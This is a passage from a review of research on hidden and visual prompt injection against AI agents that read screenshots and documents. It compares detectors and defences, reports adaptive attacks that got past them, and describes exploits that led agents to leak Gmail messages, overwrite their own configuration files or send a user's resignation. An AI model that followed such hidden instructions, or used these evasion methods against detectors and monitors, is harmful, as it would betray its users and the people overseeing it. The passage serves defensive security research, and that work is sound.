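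SnapGuard flagged 53% of WebInject screenshots, and GPT-4o flagged none. SnapGuard may have been responding to something other than the pixel changes that people can't see. In WAInjectBench, most attack screenshots and half of the harmless ones have numbered boxes drawn around buttons and links, but the WebInject screenshots don't. These boxes add sharp edges, which SnapGuard's first check measures. Comparing the same pages with and without the altered pixels would show whether SnapGuard detected the attack. On VWA-Adv screenshots, SnapGuard's true positive rate was 13%, no higher than its false positive rate.

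SnapGuard is more relevant to faint text than the other image detectors because of its inversion step. Without that step, the average true positive rate fell from 66% to 57%. Du and colleagues also show a government form with a concealed instruction, and OCR could read parts of that instruction only in the inverted copy. But they give no separate success rate for faint text, so it is unclear how pale the words can be before SnapGuard misses them.

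SnapGuard probably wouldn't notice a glyph-shape code. Its performance held steady, and rose slightly, when the researchers added random noise to the screenshots. They think this is because it relies more on overall texture and structure than on fine detail. A few hundred slightly altered letters would barely change a page's texture, and OCR would return only the visible words.

### A guard that also receives the page's code

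In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small guard models to inspect a screenshot of a web page, the page's HTML code and the user's task. The training data included 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 mock websites. The researchers then trained them further on attacks aimed at the models themselves and on attacks that had previously got past them.

In a test with visible attacks on sites WARD hadn't been trained on, its smaller model classified 99.3% of samples correctly and its larger model 99.2%. Perplexity's detector BrowseSafe, which inspects only text, flagged 19.4% of the attacks in the same test. The general-purpose models Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 classified 96.4% and 93.5% of samples correctly without special training. GPT-4o's results in WAInjectBench therefore probably understate how well current models detect visible attacks, though Cao and colleagues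 didn't test whether newer models notice altered pixels.

WARD also rarely interrupts harmless work, raising false alarms on 0.20% to 0.35% of steps in 802 ordinary web tasks, depending on the WARD model and the agent. Each check took a little over two seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. The agents took longer than that to choose an action, so WARD could run alongside them without slowing them down.

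The tests provide little evidence about whether detectors notice faint text. WARD flagged every EIA attack, but EIA puts its words in the page's code as well as on the screen, and WARD receives both. It may have found the words in the code without being able to read them in the screenshot.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that WARD may not work against imperceptible pixel changes such as WebInject's. They consider these attacks less practical because an attacker must have access to the agent's model or a similar one, control how the page is rendered, and calculate the changes separately for each page. That is a sensible reason to deal with visible attacks first, but it doesn't apply to faint text, which requires none of those things.

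WARD's training may even make it less sensitive to letter shapes. The researchers used 193 font styles so that the guard would recognise an attack whatever it looked like. Such training rewards a model for getting the same meaning from different shapes, but it would have to notice the differences to detect a glyph-shape code.

### When the attacker knows the defence

WARD and SnapGuard both did much worse in a later test by another group. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark of 360 pages. Half were for agents that receive only a screenshot, and half for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Each page showed a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, but its button led to something harmful. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's goal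 before the defence raised an alarm.

The researchers tried each defence on a fixed set of pages and then on pages adapted to that defence. The adapted attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against 10 defence configurations for screenshot-only agents, and 91.99% against 11 configurations for the other agents. The table shows success rates for several defences.

| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed pages | Screenshot only, adapted pages | With page elements, fixed pages | With page elements, adapted pages |
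|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD, larger model | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, an action guard | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Three warning prompts | 96.5% to 98.7% | 98.7% to 99.3% | 89.4% to 93.7% | 94.8% to 97.4% |
| Examples of safe reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Adaptation explains only part of the high averages, because most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. WARD let nearly all of these attacks through, although it stopped every harmful action in a separate test with older pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. One likely reason is that WARD keeps only the text and tag names from a page's code, which would leave out the address behind a button.

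SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all its alarms came from the edge check, and that plain borders around some screenshots had triggered that check. This also makes its WebInject result more doubtful, since it suggests that a page's layout can trigger an alarm whether or not the page contains an attack.

Retraining could close the gap, but it also produced many false positives. After the researchers trained WARD on their own pages, no fixed attack succeeded. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained guard flagged 38.9% of the pages for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% of the pages for other agents. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

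The researchers tested three warnings about malicious content, and none helped the agents. Showing the agents examples of safe reasoning reduced successful attacks on the screenshot-only agent but not on the other one.

DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, the screenshot and a summary of what the agent has done so far. It reduced successful attacks on both agents tested, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with one agent and 5 of 60 with the other. These tests used Qwen3-VL-8B in place of DeAction's original model, which might do better.

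All the pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI were visible, and Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel-level changes, so the results apply only indirectly to hidden changes to letter shapes. They are most relevant to action guards, which can flag an agent that suddenly tries to download a file while looking for a hotel, whether the instruction came from a pop-up, faint text or, in theory, a glyph-shape code. But DeAction also receives the screenshot, so a hidden instruction that influenced the agent might influence the guard as well. An action guard also offers little protection if the attack only changes what a model writes in a summary.

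### Hidden text in documents

Detectors perform best on hidden text when they can inspect the original file. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that searches PDFs and web pages for passages resembling any of ten suspicious phrases. When it finds one, it compares the words stored in the file with an OCR reading of that part of the page.

PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 test files. These covered nine ways of hiding text, including text in the same colour as its background, tiny text, text outside the page and mismatched fonts. The font test used a font that showed nothing. A font that displayed different words should also cause a mismatch, but the tests didn't include one.

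The tool also found the hidden instructions in 113 real documents, most of them CVs and research papers, and did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. This result is less impressive because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for common attack phrases, some of which are also on the tool's own list. The tool's first step might miss an instruction with unusual wording. It would also miss a false detail, such as the wrong state in Tritium's contract, because it doesn't resemble an instruction.

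PhantomLint flagged only 3 of 3,257 papers accepted at ICML, a major AI conference, and all three were false alarms. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in some of them. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a conference but slow for someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

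Faint text is a problem for this approach because OCR can read some words that people can't. Murray noticed that Tesseract could read text that was nearly the same shade as the page. PhantomLint would then treat the text as visible and not flag it. It therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, so that the output is closer to what a person can read.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) looked for signs of hidden instructions in the PDF file. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and trained a detector on both the extracted text and structural details such as tiny type and text placed off the page. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.96. When they compared 973 infected files with harmless versions made from the same documents, the detector gave the infected file the higher score every time. PromptGuard, which received only the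 extracted text, missed most of the attacks.

Those results may not carry over to real documents. A classifier that used only the text got a perfect score, but further checks showed it relied on accidental clues in the generated files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed the clues they knew about before training their main detector, and they don't claim it works reliably on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

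The CrackedPDFs benchmark doesn't show whether the detector would notice a message stored purely in the shapes of visible letters. Such a message adds no text to extract, and the researchers kept an infected file only if software could extract the hidden passage's marker from it as text. They applied this rule even to the group of attacks called "microglyph steganography", which sounds like a code based on glyph shapes.

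*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) covers PDFs that give a model the wrong text without containing any hidden passage, so a detector that searches for hidden instructions would find nothing in them.

### How a detector might find altered letters

A detector could find glyph-shape codes without the codebook by checking whether a page contains several versions of the same letter. In a screenshot of ordinary text, every "a" in the same font and size looks nearly identical, apart from small differences in how it lines up with the pixels. A program could therefore sort the copies of each letter by shape and flag the page if they formed distinct groups. If the original PDF is available, comparing the letter outlines directly should be even easier.

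Document forensics is a starting point for detecting these changes. Murray notes that investigators have long used OCR to detect forgeries, and cites a study of scanned documents in which someone had copied part of a page and pasted it elsewhere. Comparing parts of a page with each other can provide evidence of this kind of forgery, since the copying can leave two areas that match too closely. The same approach can provide evidence of a glyph-shape code, which leaves letters that should match but don't.

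A detector like this would probably work best on screenshots, because printing and scanning make every letter slightly different, which could hide the groups. Some harmless pages would also trigger it because they mix similar fonts or use a font with several versions of a letter. Finding the groups wouldn't show whether the page contained an instruction or just a watermark for tracing leaks.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

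In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies above tried that combination. The results for adversarial changes come from altered pictures and whole pages, not from changes to letters alone. Except for the SnapGuard example, the results for faint text come from pages or files that also stored the words as text.

| Way of hiding | Text detectors | Document checkers | Image detectors | Page guard (WARD) | Action guard (DeAction) |
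|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyph-shape codes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Faint text | Tested, with mixed results | Tested and caught | Caught in one SnapGuard example; no success rate | Tested and caught, with the page's code available | Untested |
| Adversarial changes | Tested and mostly missed | Untested | Tested and mostly missed; SnapGuard's 53% on WebInject is doubtful | Untested | Untested |
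| Mismatched fonts | Untested | Tested and caught, with a blank font | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Text that appears when an image shrinks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

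## What protects a system when nothing is detected?

Software can help protect against a hidden instruction without detecting it, by cleaning the image before the model receives it, showing the user what the model received, or limiting what the model can do. Developers need these measures because determined attackers get past most other defences. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences, including one that marks outside text as untrusted.

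### Shrinking and compressing the image

Resizing and compression discard fine detail, so they should do the most damage to messages that depend on it. Chen and colleagues tried both on images from their Repeat-After-Me attack, which puts a readable line of text at the top of a picture to make a model call a harmful tool. To resize each image, they halved its resolution and then enlarged it again, which blurs the letters. In two other tests, GPT-5-mini transcribed the image, and the model under attack received both the transcript and the picture. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

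| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving and enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript with suspected commands removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Full transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Blurring nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but Gemini still followed the planted instructions more than half the time. The images were tuned against undefended models, so an attacker who expected the blurring might do better. The planted text was also visible, so these results are only a rough guide to how well blurring works against hidden text.

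Small pixel changes can survive mild processing. *PrivMark* (2026) uses them to stop VLMs from revealing private details in an image. On LLaVA-1.5, the changes kept 96% of their effect after the image was shrunk slightly and 84% after light JPEG compression. Heavy compression left 49% but visibly degraded the picture. Changes meant to mislead a model might hold up about as well, though this depends on the model. Shrinking pages nearly cancelled the effect of Han and colleagues' watermarks on Qwen but not on InternVL.

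Resizing is meant to remove hidden text, but it can also reveal it to the model, as Trail of Bits found with text that appears only in the smaller image. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made images that exploit this effect. Their attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four closed models, but it depended on severe shrinking, and the rate was only 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336 by 336. In a test with web agents, about 4% of attacks changed what the agent did. Generic changes to the input gave little protection, but a purpose-built consistency check cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

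Codes hidden in letter shapes would probably survive ordinary resizing and compression, as CoreMark did in Meng and colleagues' tests. Shrinking the image severely would merge the strokes that hold the message, but it would also make small print unreadable.

### Adjusting the contrast

Software that adjusts contrast can darken faint text until people can read it, or erase it by turning the palest shades plain white. Zhang and colleagues think that enhancing the contrast of screenshots could do either, but they did not measure the effect.

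Adjusting a picture to expose hidden text helps only if somebody looks at the result. If the software passes the adjusted picture straight to the model, the adjustment may help the attacker. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of their planted text to almost nothing, its success rate fell from 47% to zero on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Darkening the text again would presumably make the attack succeed more often on those two models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 77% of the time even at the lowest contrast.

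Erasing pale shades seems safer, but it would also delete pencil notes and faded stamps. Neither adjustment would remove a code like FontCode's, which doesn't depend on shades of grey.

### Setting the words afresh

The most thorough way to clean a page is to read it with OCR, discard the picture and render the text again in a standard font. Like retyping, this should destroy any message stored in letter shapes, though nobody appears to have measured how well it works as a defence. Chen and colleagues' transcripts don't test it, because the model still received the original picture.

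Fresh typesetting also removes pixel patterns computed to mislead a VLM. If the attacker designed the pattern to mislead the OCR program instead, the newly typeset text would contain the false words.

With faint text, this kind of cleaning can be worse than no cleaning. OCR may pick up words that a person would miss, and the new page would show them in the same black type as everything else. The attack on Comet by Chaikin and Sahib, which used pale blue text on a yellow background, seems to have worked through such a step. Drawing the transcript as an image, as the Pictionary defence does with ordinary text, would reduce the danger but not remove it, by keeping some of the model's tendency to ignore commands in pictures.

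The new page also loses signatures, stamps and much of the layout. OCR errors become harder to notice, because a misread digit looks as crisp as a correct one.

### Showing the user what the model received

A user can catch a hidden instruction only if the software shows the input the model received. For a picture, that means a preview made after all resizing, as Trail of Bits recommends. For a system that extracts text, it means the extracted text. Someone checking the contract in Tritium's test would then see "Delaware" in the extracted text and "Maryland" on the page.

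A transcript shows every extracted word in ordinary type, so unlike a preview, it can also expose faint text. Although OCR makes a faint command more dangerous to the model, the transcript makes the command easier for a person to catch.

Neither display would reveal a glyph-shape code, though a model that receives only the transcript doesn't receive the code either.

All of this assumes that people will read a full transcript of every document they open, but few will. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that requires less reading, in which the user approves only the passage that the agent needs for its task. Its security depends on users not approving anything malicious.

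### Separating content from authority

Limits on an agent's authority work differently, because they are designed for cases where the model is misled. An agent that has no means of sending money can't follow an instruction to send it, whether the instruction arrived in faint text, letter shapes or plain black type. But an agent normally has to look at a page to use it, which exposes the agent to whatever the page contains.

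In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models. The first, a planner, never receives the screen. It writes a complete program from the user's request, with branches for situations that might come up, such as a cookie notice. The second model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries, such as where a button is. Planted text can't add an action, because the program is already fixed.

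This protection makes the system much less useful. The paper reports that the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude could do without protection.

Even a fixed plan doesn't fully protect against changes that people can't see, because an attacker can still trick the second model into sending the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues did this with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement and, separately, with computed pixel changes to an advertisement. Versions of both attacks got past the extra checks they had added.

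Untrusted Content Masking, built by Nikolić and colleagues, shows the agent a page but covers everything that outsiders may have written, such as reviews and comments. If the agent needs a fact from a covered area, it asks a separate model, which can reply only with a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. These replies can't contain an instruction. None of the strengthened attacks from the WASP benchmark succeeded. On the researchers' own test sites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks on the programming site GitLab required whole sentences from covered areas, so the researchers added user approval for those.

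*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest evaluation of such a design. Its agent also receives a page with the outside content covered, but it plans one step at a time. Suppose a shop owner asks it to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. Before any model reads the review, the agent writes a short program that fetches the review's text and types it into that field. The review determines what gets typed but can't change where the text goes. Another model finds the field on the covered page, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click.

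The researchers ran 400 web tasks five times with each of three models, 6,000 runs in all. The protected agent completed 53.55% of them and an unprotected one 55.12%. Foerster and colleagues' design completed 13.17%, about a quarter of the unprotected rate, which is close to the share it kept on first attempts in its own tests. The effect of protection varied by model and site. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the protected agent did 20.4 points better than the unprotected one on a shop administration site, while with Claude Opus 5 its largest loss on any site was 13.4 points. Tasks also took about three times as long with protection.

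None of the 6,000 runs contained an attack, so the case for Secure-CUA's security depends on a proof. That proof holds only if the system correctly labels everything an attacker could have written. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labelling rules by hand. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model work out the labels from a page's code, it missed no outside content on Reddit, but on GitLab it wrongly left 8.5% of the groups of page elements uncovered.

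Both systems get their labels from the page's code, which a scan or bare screenshot doesn't have. For these images, a developer would have to treat the whole image as untrusted and let the model that reads it return only limited kinds of answer. Those answers could still be wrong, since a rule that allows only a number would also accept a false amount.

### Confirmation and access

Many agents ask for approval before making a purchase or sending an email. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fails if the misled model decides when to ask, because planted text can make a dangerous action look routine. They argue that the type of action should trigger the request, regardless of how the model interprets the screen.

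The files that define what an agent may do also need protection. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent that answered messages on Discord, and sent it text together with an altered image. The agent overwrote one of its configuration files in 90% of trials with GPT-5.5 and in every trial with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked 32% of the time on Gemini. Chen and colleagues also reproduced the attack on a real OpenClaw agent. The agent loads its configuration files as trusted instructions each time it starts, so one successful image could authorise harmful actions later.

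According to Nikolić and colleagues' summary, Google's design for agents in Chrome does not rely only on the model exposed to web content. A second model, isolated from web content, vets each action, and the browser restricts the agent's data access to sites relevant to the task.

### The Comet audit

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. The auditors did the work in April 2025 and published their account in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. They first mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers through the assistant's tools, then built five exploits. In each, the user only asked for a summary of a web page, but the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

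The planted instructions were disguised as security checks, system messages, the user's own words or help with the summary. One exploit worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent, which shows that a model's judgement can be unpredictable.

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment, including risks specific to AI.
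- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different rules for each.
- Test systematically with real prompt injection techniques, and repeat the tests regularly.
- Give the agent only the permissions that its main function needs, and check what it can actually reach.
- Validate, clean and monitor the AI's input as one would any other untrusted input.

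The fourth is the most relevant to undetected attacks. All five exploits required the assistant to open the user's Gmail while summarising an unrelated page. Without that access, they would have failed no matter how the instructions reached the model.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Yet the screenshot flaw that Chaikin and Sahib disclosed in October 2025 came from mixing outside content with the user's words, which the second recommendation warns against. Chaikin and Sahib advised browser makers to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and to start it only when the user explicitly asks.

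### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, launched with a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites and a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't access the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need an account. It also describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks, but it says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

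OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs isn't enough and that developers should limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. The post cites an attack from 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing. ChatGPT now has a safeguard called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then shows the user what would be sent, or blocks it. Because Safe Url checks what leaves the system, it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instruction. However, OpenAI says elsewhere that its link protections aim to prevent quiet leaks through web addresses and don't ensure that a page is free of harmful instructions.

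OpenAI's posts give no overall failure rate, while Anthropic has published several. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in November 2025 with an attacker that combined techniques known to work. In February 2026, it released figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and VentureBeat reported them. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* quotes the company's results for Claude Opus 5.

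| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, current safeguards | Under 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

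These figures don't form a single trend because the 1.4% is a share of individual attacks, whereas the 57.1% is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. The second measure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying. Zero successes in 129 scenarios could also occur with a true rate of about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The improvement is large, but Anthropic still warns on its help page that "the risk is not zero".

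None of these figures is specific to instructions that people can't see. Anthropic says its classifiers look for hidden text and manipulated images, but it doesn't report a separate rate for them. Its other protections don't depend on finding the text. Anthropic blocks some kinds of site, has Claude ask before opening financial ones, and recommends a browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. But in the side panel's default mode, Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something seems to need approval. This automated check can use the latest screenshot, so a hidden instruction might reach it too.

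### One scanned invoice

Suppose a small firm receives a scanned invoice by email, and an employee asks an AI assistant to read it and prepare the payment. The scan contains an instruction that neither the employee nor any detector has noticed. Nobody has published a test of this whole sequence, so the outcomes are inferences from results on its separate parts.

Resizing and compression come first. They might ruin a computed pixel pattern or very small, faint text, but a code carried by letter shapes could survive both. Resizing might also reveal text designed to appear at the new size.

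Fresh typesetting then removes any code in the letter shapes. If the instruction was in faint text, it may now be in plain black type. An employee who reads the transcript before the assistant uses it would find a sentence that doesn't seem to be on the invoice. A changed digit in the total would be much easier to miss.

Next, the firm's software lets the model that reads the invoice return only a supplier from the firm's own list, a date and an amount. An instruction to forward emails or pay a new account fits none of these, however well it was hidden. But a false amount or the wrong supplier from the list would still fit.

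The software, not the model, then asks the employee to approve the payment. It takes the account number from the firm's records and shows the amount beside the original scan. The employee would catch a false total by comparing the two carefully, but might approve it if hurried.

The last layer of protection is limiting what the assistant can access and do. If it can draft payments but not release them, and can open this one email but not the rest of the mailbox, the worst it can do is leave a wrong payment waiting for approval.
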